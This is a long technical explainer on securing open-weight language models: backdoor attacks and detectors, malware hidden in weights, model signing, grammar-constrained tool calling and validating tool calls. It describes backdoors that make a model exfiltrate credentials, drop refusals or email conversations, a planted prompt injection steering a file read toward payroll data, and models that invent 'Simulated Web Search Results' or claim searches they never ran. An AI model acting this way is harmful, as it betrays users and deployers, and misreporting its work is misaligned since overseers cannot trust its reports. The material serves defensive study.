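ProjectDiscovery, a security company, fine-tuned a model on a few hundred examples of tool use and ran it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a script, which sent out the project's credentials. The model contained only the script's address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack long after people had installed the model. In tests, the model produced the attacker's command for all 50 prompts with the trigger and the correct tool call for all 50 without it. The experiment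 cost less than $50.

A result of 50 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 94 percent. The researchers also trained the model on Codex's own system prompt and tools, so the backdoor might work less well in a different agent. But an attacker needs little poisoned data. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 made the backdoor fire on 75 to 98 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the training run. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at least 99 percent.

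In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. This model has a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that it looks up for short runs of tokens. A learned gate controls how strongly those values affect the rest of the model. The researchers altered only the six tensors that process the values after lookup, which make up 0.019 percent of all parameters, and left the table unchanged.

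Their backdoor turned off the model's refusals. They trained a separate altered model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests and measured how often each one gave a harmful answer.

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

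One altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference small enough to be chance. A buyer who compared the two on a benchmark would have no reason to suspect that one had been altered.

The researchers argue that their attack needs less access than earlier ones because companies may store memory tables separately, with weaker protection. That argument doesn't apply to the Qwen model they attacked. Its memory parameters are in the same files as the other weights, so an attacker has to replace part of the main checkpoint.

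### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later sell customers a tiny change that guarantees approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount they request.

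Their first result covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and the model changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Assuming nobody can forge signatures, a person without the secret key can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even by querying both. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who can read the weights, because they might notice the added check.

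The second result applies to people checking a model who have its weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random neurons, but not the transformers used as language models. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard to solve, as much of modern cryptography does. For the single-layer networks, it assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem that involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

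Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier. A detector may still catch the cruder backdoors that attackers actually plant.

Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such a backdoor can't keep its trigger rule secret in the way a cryptographic key stays secret. The argument has two steps:

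1. Suppose that an attacker's training procedure turns *m* labelled examples into a model that recognizes the trigger. A defender with *m* labelled examples can run the same procedure and also obtain a model that recognizes it.
2. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender fails, but so does the attacker's own training.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

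The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have them. The result is therefore more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. It also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly, as in Lazarus, or tamper with the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction.

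### What current detectors catch

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it relies on three signs of poisoning:

- A poisoned model tends to memorize its poisoned training examples, so the right prompts can make it reproduce them.
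- When the trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it in an unusual pattern, and the output becomes much less random.
- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner first extracts memorized text from the model, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs the model's files, but no prior knowledge of the trigger and no additional training. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. Microsoft claims a low rate of false alarms but does not present the scanner as a way to find every backdoor.

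Lazarus would probably be harder for this method because its attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned examples that it could memorize. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes another attack, MetaBackdoor, which has no trigger phrase to extract. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo used the length of the input as the trigger, so a long conversation can set off the backdoor by itself. In one demonstration, once the conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to an attacker in 75 percent of trials. Three existing defences failed or caught the attack only by accident. After substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40 percent of the time, so a company can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

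A backdoor can also remain inactive until after the security check. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that works only after the user adapts the model to a new task. Two of six published defences rated all six poisoned models clean, and a third detected the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. A fourth suppressed the backdoor but made the model unusable. A user should therefore test the adapted model as well as the download, although detecting the backdoor still requires finding the trigger.

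Comparing a model with its original weights is more reliable than examining it alone. Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. In its experience, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few groups of weights. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look for them, but Microsoft says reliable detection needs the original weights.

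This comparison works well for Lazarus but would probably not expose ProjectDiscovery's model, which was fine-tuned with the same method that many honest publishers use. Its changes may therefore look like any other fine-tuning. A comparison shows that someone has changed a model and where, but not always why.

### Files hidden inside the numbers

An attacker can also use a model's weights to store hidden data. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its rough size, and 23 fraction bits that give the remaining precision. If a weight is 0.02, changing its lowest eight bits moves it by at most 0.0000005, or about 0.0024 percent. A model with a billion 32-bit weights can therefore hold a gigabyte of an attacker's data with almost no effect on its answers.

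In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid malware in a model's weights by keeping the first of each weight's four bytes within a normal range and replacing the other three. To limit the damage, they overwrote neurons that the model could do without. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier while reducing its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and none of the 58 antivirus engines they tried flagged it. Later researchers hid data in the lowest bits and filled slightly more than 48 percent of a model's size (*On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, 2023).

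Malware hidden in a model's weights can't run by itself. The loader treats the bytes as numbers and the model only multiplies and adds them, so a separate program has to extract the bytes, put them in order and run the reassembled file. *EvilModel* assumes that this program is already on the victim's computer. Such an attacker can already run code there, so the model is mainly a way to deliver a large file without attracting attention.

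Rounding the weights destroys most data hidden this way. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps roughly the first two bytes of a 32-bit number. Converting an *EvilModel* file to bfloat16 would remove at least two of every three hidden bytes, so the hidden program couldn't run. Adding random noise also works; for the weight of 0.02, noise spread over a range of 0.0000005 is enough to scramble the lowest eight bits.

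Both methods slightly change the model, so the user should run the same test questions before and after to measure the loss of accuracy. The loss is often small. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that the models needed only limited precision, so researchers could overwrite the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers. Rounding off those bits will therefore probably have little effect on accuracy.

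An attacker who expects rounding can hide data in higher bits and store each piece several times, but this leaves less space and does more damage to the model. In bfloat16, changing the lowest bit of 0.02 moves it by about 0.6 percent. Rounding also does not reliably remove a backdoor, because a good conversion preserves the model's behaviour, including anything an attacker trained into it.

### Values that break the model

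Some harmful values are easy to find because floating-point formats reserve certain bit patterns for them. These values are infinity and NaN, the result of undefined operations such as zero divided by zero. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN weight can make all the model's output useless. The safetensors loader checks only the header, so someone who wants to rule out infinities and NaNs has to read every value.

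Compressed weights need a different check. In one common GGUF format, each block of 32 weights consists of 32 small integers and one shared scale, and the program calculates

weight = scale × integer

With a scale of 0.01, the integer −7 stands for a weight of −0.07. The integers can't be NaN, but the scale can, and a NaN scale makes all 32 weights NaN. A finite scale can also be far too large. The largest one this format can store can give weights of more than 8 million, so the check should also reject scales outside a sensible range.

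Which values a check should reject depends on the format and the model. A scale of zero is normal for a block of zeros, and one of GGUF's 4-bit formats uses negative scales. Some models deliberately store negative infinity in a mask that blocks attention to later tokens. llama.cpp's check for invalid values is off by default, and the user can turn it on with `--check-tensors`. Such a check prevents failures and some denial-of-service attacks, but it does not find backdoors or well-hidden data, because these consist of ordinary finite numbers.

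### Signing a model

If nobody can reliably judge weights by inspecting them, it matters a great deal who made them and whether anyone has changed them since. Google (2025) gives this as the reason for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, publishes a signature format that covers a whole model, including its configuration and tokenizer. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of each file. This is a short number that changes if anyone changes the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
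2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. It computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any file has changed, is missing or is not on the list, it refuses to load the model.

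Suppose an attacker replaces the chat template of a signed model. The template's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, the signature becomes invalid. The attacker can sign the new manifest with a different key, but then the signature no longer belongs to the expected publisher.

The last check works only if the user knows which publisher to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the user to enter the signer's identity and the service that verified it. The Sigstore project lets people sign software with an existing online account instead of managing a long-lived key. If a user copies the identity from a fake repository, the impostor's signature will pass the check.

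Fogel and colleagues tested a signed manifest against their own attack on Qwen's memory. Their verifier accepted the original checkpoint, rejected the altered one and identified the six changed tensors. A verifier that checked only the memory table would have missed the attack, because the table hadn't changed.

There seems to be no public count of how many models carry an OpenSSF signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labeled "alpha", which developers normally use for early software. The software has strong backing, but that is weak evidence that it is widely used.

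### Provenance before behaviour

As with a signed pickle, a valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key or account signed these exact files, not that the model behaves well. A publisher can sign a backdoored model knowingly, or unknowingly if someone poisoned the training data, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's build system can get a malicious model signed. Checking the signature also can't detect later changes to the weights in memory.

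Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance on open-weight models in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior." They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The order makes sense because test results are useful only if the company knows that the model it tested is the one it will run. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, but they don't tell companies to reject every unsigned model.

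Signing becomes harder when several people have worked on a model. One company may train it, a second person fine-tune it, and a third compress it into GGUF. Fine-tuning and compression change the weights, so the first company's signature no longer matches the files. The guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's safeguards even if it performs its tasks as well as before, so the original's safety tests may not apply either. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes signing both full-precision and compressed weights, but it is one person's proposal and not a standard.

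A user who only needs a smaller file can verify the original publisher's weights and compress them locally instead of relying on a stranger's conversion. Someone who wants a third party's fine-tuned version has to trust that third party, but a signed original at least provides a reliable baseline for the comparison Microsoft recommends.

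## Restricting tool calls with a grammar as the model writes them

Even a model whose origin is certain can write a tool call that no program can parse, because it chooses each token by probability. Constrained decoding, which vLLM's stricter tool-calling modes use, prevents this by applying a grammar as the model writes. At each step, software called a grammar engine decides which tokens to block.

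### One step of masking

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give an exact rule for which tokens the engine allows. If L is the set of valid strings and *x* is the text so far, the engine allows token *v* when there is some text *y* for which

*x* followed by *v* followed by *y* is in L

The engine allows a token only if some continuation could complete a call that fits the grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

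Suppose a tool argument must be `add` or `sub`, and the model has just written the opening quotation mark. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.70, the engine divides each of their probabilities by 0.70.

| Token | Model's probability | Can it still become `add` or `sub`? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.714 |
| `delete` | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `sub` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.214 |
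| `su` | 0.05 | Yes, if `b` follows | 0.071 |

If the model picks `su`, the engine next allows only tokens that begin with `b`.

The mask blocks `delete` but doesn't address why it had a probability of 0.30. Perhaps the user asked to delete something, which the tool can't do. Without a mask, the program would receive `delete` in 30 percent of cases and could report an error, but with the mask it receives a valid `add` or `sub` and runs it. A developer can avoid this by adding a value such as `unsupported` to the list of allowed values.

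The guarantee also covers only finished calls. The engine lets the model stop only at the end of a valid string, but the server may reach its length limit first and return an incomplete call. The program should therefore check why generation stopped.

### States and stacks

A fixed list of values is a regular language, so a machine with a few states can recognize it. In the example, the states are the possible beginnings of `add` and `sub`. The engine can calculate the mask for each state before the model starts writing and then look it up. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how Outlines, an open-source library, compiles a whole JSON Schema into such a machine. The machine can be large. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured median compilation times of 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema for Outlines on five collections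 of real schemas.

Parsing JSON with unlimited nesting requires a stack to track open lists and objects, and the engine can't prepare a mask for every possible stack. The simplest solution is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. That is about 128,000 tokens per step for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

Tokens make this harder because their boundaries don't match those of the grammar. A single token may consist of a quotation mark and a closing brace, which end a string and the object around it. That token may be valid if the string is in an object, but not if it is in a list, which needs a closing square bracket. The engine has to look further down the stack to tell the difference. A tokenizer can also split one character over two tokens, since many characters outside the English alphabet take up several bytes. The engine XGrammar therefore works with bytes instead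 of characters (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *XGrammar*).

### Avoiding a check of every token

At each position in a grammar rule, most tokens are valid or invalid regardless of what the rest of the stack contains, and XGrammar marks these in advance. It checks the tokens that run past the end of the current rule, such as the quotation mark with a brace, while the model is writing. Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 of these tokens with a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary. XGrammar also works out what text can follow each rule, which lets it reject most of them in advance and leaves 120 to check.

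llguidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which each token is below its own shorter beginnings. If the parser rejects `del`, the engine can skip `delete`, `deleted` and every other token that starts the same way.

Li and colleagues propose parser stack classification, which eliminates the token-by-token check. They proved that the parser stacks on which a given token is accepted form a regular language, even though the grammar is context-free. A finite-state machine can therefore read the stack and determine whether to allow the token. They merge the machines for all tokens into one, and each of its final states points to a precomputed mask. The engine reads the stack once per step, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

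The table shows their measurements of the average time to calculate one mask with the Llama 3 vocabulary.

| Engine | JSON schemas | SQL | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26.3 ms | 324.7 ms | 309.5 ms |
| llguidance | 0.073 ms | 0.83 ms | 1.35 ms |
| Parser stack classification | 0.0023 ms | 0.0026 ms | 0.0024 ms |

The XGrammar figures are hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' claim that their engine adds almost no delay. In Geng and colleagues' tests, an unconstrained model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 milliseconds per token on one GPU. XGrammar calculates the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, but 26 milliseconds for the mask is longer than the model takes. The difference may come from the grammars, the use of a single CPU thread, or the newer version of XGrammar, which has a different kind of parser. Both groups measured their own engine against competitors.

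llguidance already adds only about 0.5 percent to a 15-millisecond step, so most users would barely notice a faster engine. The improvement matters more for very small models and for servers that generate many answers at once. It also has a price. Preparing one JSON schema took about 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory with the Llama 3 vocabulary, and preparing the SQL grammar took 78 minutes and 255 GiB. Li and colleagues calculate that a JSON schema repays its preparation after 20 to 40 seconds of generation, but for models with at most 1 billion parameters, which favour their method. With larger models it would take much longer.

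A grammar can make generation faster. When only one continuation is possible, such as the name of a required field, the engine can insert the text without running the model. Guidance does this. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function-call schemas, it took 6.4 milliseconds per token, less than half the unconstrained model's time, while llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30 milliseconds.

### When each request brings different tools

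An agent may have hundreds of tools, and users may have access to different ones, so the server often needs a new grammar for each request. Compiling it from scratch delays the first token. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses masks for any parts that two grammars share, and calculates many of the remaining masks only when the model reaches the relevant part of the grammar. The researchers report compilation more than six times faster than with earlier engines.

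XGrammar-2 also handles output that mixes ordinary text with tool calls. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a call to a known tool. The engine then switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments, and back to free text when the call ends. It therefore enforces the grammar only after a correct tag. If the model misspelled the tool's name, the engine would presumably treat the whole call as ordinary text, and the program would have to detect the missing call.

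### Turning a JSON Schema into a grammar

Developers rarely write these grammars by hand. They describe a tool's arguments in JSON Schema, and the engine converts the description. Suppose a tool requires an operation, `add` or `sub`, and a whole number from 0 to 100. One possible grammar is

```
call    → {"op": op, "amount": amount}
op      → "add" | "sub"
amount  → digit | nonzero digit | 100
digit   → 0 | nonzero
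nonzero → 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

In the third line, the vertical bars separate one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and 100. The schema sets a numerical limit, but the grammar can only describe which digits may follow one another.

Converting a schema into a grammar can lose part of the schema's meaning. JSON allows the fields of an object in any order, and six fields have 720 possible orders, so a converter may allow only one. The grammar then blocks some valid calls, which is usually harmless because the program that receives the call ignores the order. A rule that all items in a list must differ is harder to enforce, because the engine would have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. If the converter ignores this rule, the model can write a call that the developer thought was impossible. Rejecting the schema is safer because the developer then learns that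 the engine can't enforce the rule.

Lists also complicate the grammar. Alpay and Sarioglu (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability*, converted 9,558 real schemas and found that only 8.4 percent produced linear grammars, in which each rule refers to at most one other rule. Most of the rest were nonlinear because they contained variable-length lists, and the usual rule for a list refers to both an item and the remaining items. Faster algorithms exist for linear grammars, but few real schemas would benefit unless they were converted differently. This is sometimes possible. For example, a list of whole numbers is a regular language, so a linear grammar can describe it.

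### What JSONSchemaBench measured

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from function definitions, web services and configuration files, and used most of them to test six frameworks. They counted how many schemas each framework accepted and how many of those led to valid output. The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas that led to valid output. Each framework got one attempt per schema, with 40 seconds to compile the grammar and another 40 to generate the output.

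| Framework | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

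For function calls, the open-source frameworks raised the share of valid output from 90 percent to between 93 and 96. The difference was much larger on hard schemas, where the unconstrained model rarely succeeded. OpenAI accepted few of the hard schemas but had a compliance rate of 100 percent on those it accepted, compared with 69 percent for Guidance. Outlines' rate was 6 percent, but Geng and colleagues attribute its low rates mainly to timeouts rather than invalid output.

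The commercial services ran their own models, while the open-source frameworks all used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Guidance did best on most of the collections, but the benchmark is in its developers' online repository. The figures date from early 2025, and the frameworks have changed since.

Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, to find out how the four open-source frameworks fail. The table gives the number of categories in which each kind of failure happened at least once.

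| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not compile a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Blocked valid JSON | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Allowed invalid JSON | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted almost every schema but failed to enforce some rule in 38 categories. This is the worst kind of failure for security because the developer gets no warning. A program that relies on the schema should check the finished arguments with an ordinary JSON Schema validator, which adds very little overhead.

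Errors seem to come mainly from converting the schema to a grammar, not from the masking. Li and colleagues tested their method, parser stack classification, on 1,000 schemas whose converted grammars had already classified every example correctly. XGrammar handled 100 percent of the examples correctly, llguidance 99.9 percent and parser stack classification 99.6 percent. Li and colleagues attribute their method's errors to the component that splits text into grammar symbols, which misread some characters that the tokenizer had split across tokens.

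### What the model providers guarantee

According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that compiles a developer's schema into a grammar and guarantees output that conforms to it. Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema. With the benchmark's résumé schema in the prompt, the models produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts, but all three providers rejected that schema in the grammar mode. With the 369-field schema for financial filings, neither method produced any valid output.

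Most tools have far fewer arguments than that, so developers should have less trouble with tool calls. Still, OpenAI rejected 11 percent of the function-call schemas in JSONSchemaBench, and Gemini rejected 14 percent. The providers may support more features now, but *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (October 2026) notes that strictness still depends on the provider and version.

A guarantee about the format of an answer may not cover tool arguments in the same way, so developers should test every tool's schema on the model version they use, and test again when the version changes. If the provider rejects a schema, the program should stop with an error rather than automatically retry without strict mode, because the retry would remove the guarantee when the schema is unusual.

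### Why masking changes the odds

Masking guarantees valid output, but it changes how often the model produces each valid string. In the example with `add` and `sub`, suppose that after `su` the model would continue with `b` only 10 percent of the time, because it usually writes `sum`. Suppose also that it always closes the string after a complete word. Without a mask, its probability of writing a valid word is

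0.50 + 0.15 + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.655

Among these valid answers, `add` has a share of 0.50 / 0.655, or 76.3 percent, and `sub` has 23.7 percent. With the mask, every `su` becomes `sub`, so the shares are 71.4 percent for `add` and 28.6 percent for `sub`.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula for the correct probability of each token. Let p(*v* | *x*) be the model's own probability of token *v* after text *x*, and let h(*x*) be the probability that the unconstrained model would turn *x* into a valid string. Then

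correct probability of *v* = p(*v* | *x*) × h(*x* followed by *v*) / h(*x*)

For `su`, this is 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.655, or about 0.008, but masking gives it 0.071. The mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to reach it.

The error can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may continue only with zeros. The 17 valid strings are `00000` and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives all five-digit strings the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then add only zeros, so `00000` has a probability of 1/2.

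Correcting the distortion exactly would require computing, for each allowed token, the total probability of all valid endings that could follow it, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. It proposes training the model with the mask on and rewarding good complete outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a sampling method that always produces valid strings and gets closer to the correct probabilities the longer it runs. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that the same distortion affects speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them.

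For tool calls, the distortion matters most when an early token commits the model to a branch it would rarely have completed. This could happen, for example, when two tools have names that start the same way.

### Valid calls with wrong values

Blocking a token can also make a value wrong. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that would answer `89,000` where the grammar requires a plain number. The engine blocks the comma, and the model may then write `890000`, which is a valid number but ten times too large. In a call to a payment tool, the comma would have caused an error message, but the extra zero could cause a wrong payment.

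Measurements of the overall effect on accuracy vary. Geng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three reasoning tasks, with a schema that let it reason before answering. The model scored at least as high with each of the four open-source frameworks as it did unconstrained. The largest gain was from 80.1 to 83.8 percent, on school mathematics problems.

Smaller models can gain much more. In the parser stack classification tests, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters produced exactly the expected JSON in 28.3 percent of cases without a constraint. A general JSON grammar raised this only to 29.3 percent, but a grammar made from each task's schema raised it to 56.6 percent. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 55.6, 56.6 and 68.7 percent. Even with the schema, 43 percent of Gemma's answers and 31 percent of Llama's were wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates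 Structural Failures in Small LLMs* also describes this gap between valid structure and correct meaning, and finds that it depends on model size.

Large models do not always benefit from strict output. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it changed average first-attempt accuracy by less than 4 points on each of four tasks, but for one model, Hermes-4-405B, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. A drop that large in a model of this size may have more to do with the serving software than with masking in general.

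*The Constraint Tax* (2026) attributes such results to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation, which would explain why the studies disagree. A developer has to measure the effect on the actual tools and compare the values in the calls with known correct ones. A test that only counts valid calls will always favour the mask. For this reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) checks values as well as schema compliance.

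### When a schema for the answer blocks the tools

A developer may want a model to call tools and then give its final answer in a fixed format. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that asking for both at once can stop the tool calls completely. They gave seven models an enquiry from a lighting importer and told them to search the web and a knowledge base before answering. With only tools enabled, all seven models called tools in every run. When a schema for the final answer was added, GPT-5.4-mini still did, but the six open-weight models never called tools.

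The researchers traced the cause through the source code of SGLang, a model server. SGLang applied the grammar for the final answer from the first token. The grammar requires the output to begin with a brace, but the Qwen models they examined begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, so SGLang blocked the tag. The paper claims the grammar blocks the angle bracket at every point, which seems wrong because JSON allows that character inside a string. The conclusion still holds, since a tag inside a string would be part of the answer, not a tool call.

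Better instructions can't solve this, because the engine applies the mask after the model has calculated its probabilities. The models still made no calls when the prompt told them to or when a server setting required one. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than 20.

The failure is easy to miss because the answers look correct, and a program that checks only the format would accept them. One model filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". In other cases, a model wrote in one field that a search was necessary but did not run one.

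The main comparison used one prompt and five runs per condition, which would be weak evidence without the explanation in the source code. More than 200 further queries to one of the models gave the same result. The researchers also cite the agreement between SGLang and vLLM as evidence that the server software doesn't cause the problem, but both servers used XGrammar. The researchers don't know how GPT-5.4-mini avoids the problem.

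Their solution is to run the model in two passes. In the first, the model can use tools and has no schema for its answer. In the second, it receives the tool results, has no tools, and must follow the schema. This raised the share of sessions with tool calls from 0 to 100 percent, and every final answer still had the right format. The method requires an extra run of the model and more tokens. A single grammar that allowed either a tool call or a final answer at the start would avoid the second pass, and the switching in XGrammar-2 might be able to express such a grammar.

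### Schemas from strangers

A grammar engine protects one parser by adding a second one that reads the schema. On a public server, callers often supply the schemas, and an agent connected to other people's tools may also take in schemas from those tools.

XGrammar has had three flaws of this kind. In August 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-5CMR-4PX5-23PC* (2025) disclosed that some grammars sent the engine into infinite recursion. The advisory notes that the flaw was very easy to trigger and that several tools pass their users' grammars to XGrammar. Version 0.1.21 fixed the flaw. Two versions later, the developers added an optimizer that became extremely slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters, such as one with a huge list of permitted values. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) rates this flaw 6.9 out of 10, and version 0.1.24 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) describes a third flaw, disclosed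 in March 2026, in which deeply nested syntax crashed the program. The entry classifies it as uncontrolled recursion, the same general weakness as the first flaw, and version 0.1.32 fixed it.

Both vLLM and SGLang include XGrammar, so one caller's schema could interrupt the service for everyone on the same server. The schema doesn't have to be malicious. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process schemas with ordinary rules about the length of a list or its permitted values. Parser stack classification could cause similar trouble if a server prepared schemas on demand, because a few callers could use up the server's memory at 3 GiB per schema.

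A caller who controls the grammar can also weaken a model's refusals, so an application should use schemas its own developers wrote whenever it can, rather than accept them from callers.

If a server has to accept outside schemas, it should limit their length, nesting depth and number of permitted values before compiling them. A length limit well below 100,000 characters would have blocked grammars of the size that slowed XGrammar's optimizer. The server should also limit the size of the compiled grammar, because a schema can request a list of exactly 100,000 items in a few dozen characters.

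Compilation should run in a separate process with its own time and memory limits, so that a crash or a delay affects only the request that caused it. The engine does some of its work while the model is writing, so the time limit has to cover generation as well. The 40 seconds that Geng and colleagues allowed for each stage suit a benchmark, but a public service would need a much shorter limit.

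## Checking a tool call before running it

A grammar can force a model to write a well-formed call, but it can't ensure that the call is sensible, because the model may have copied an argument from a web page or file that an attacker wrote. The program that runs the tool should therefore treat each call as untrusted input. It should parse the call, validate it against the tool's schema, convert the values to a standard form, check them against limits, and then check the whole action against a policy.

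Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarize a sales report. The assistant has a tool, `read_file`, which should read only from the directory `/srv/reports` and return at most 100,000 bytes. Someone has planted a sentence in the report that tells the assistant to read a payroll file too, and the model writes these arguments:

```
{"path": "/srv/reports/2026/../../reports_private/pay.csv", "max_bytes": 20000}
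```

In a path, two dots mean "go up one directory".

| Check | What the program tests | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text is JSON with only one possible reading | Passes |
| Schema | `path` is a string and `max_bytes` a whole number, with no other fields | Passes |
| Standard form | Which file the path leads to | `/srv/reports_private/pay.csv` |
| Limits | The file is inside `/srv/reports` and the size is at most 100,000 | Fails: wrong directory |
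| Policy | The user's task calls for this file | Not reached |

The order of the checks matters because the path as written begins with `/srv/reports/`. A program that tested the directory before working out the path's standard form could let the call through. If the path had been `/srv/reports/2026/bonuses.csv`, the call would have passed every check except the policy check.

### Parsing without running anything

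vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder tool calls could run an attacker's code. The parser converts each argument from text to the type given in the tool's schema. When it did not recognize the type, or the schema gave none, it ran the text as code with Python's `eval`, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*. The flaw (CVE-2025-9141) affected servers that had tool calling and this parser turned on, from version 0.10.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1.

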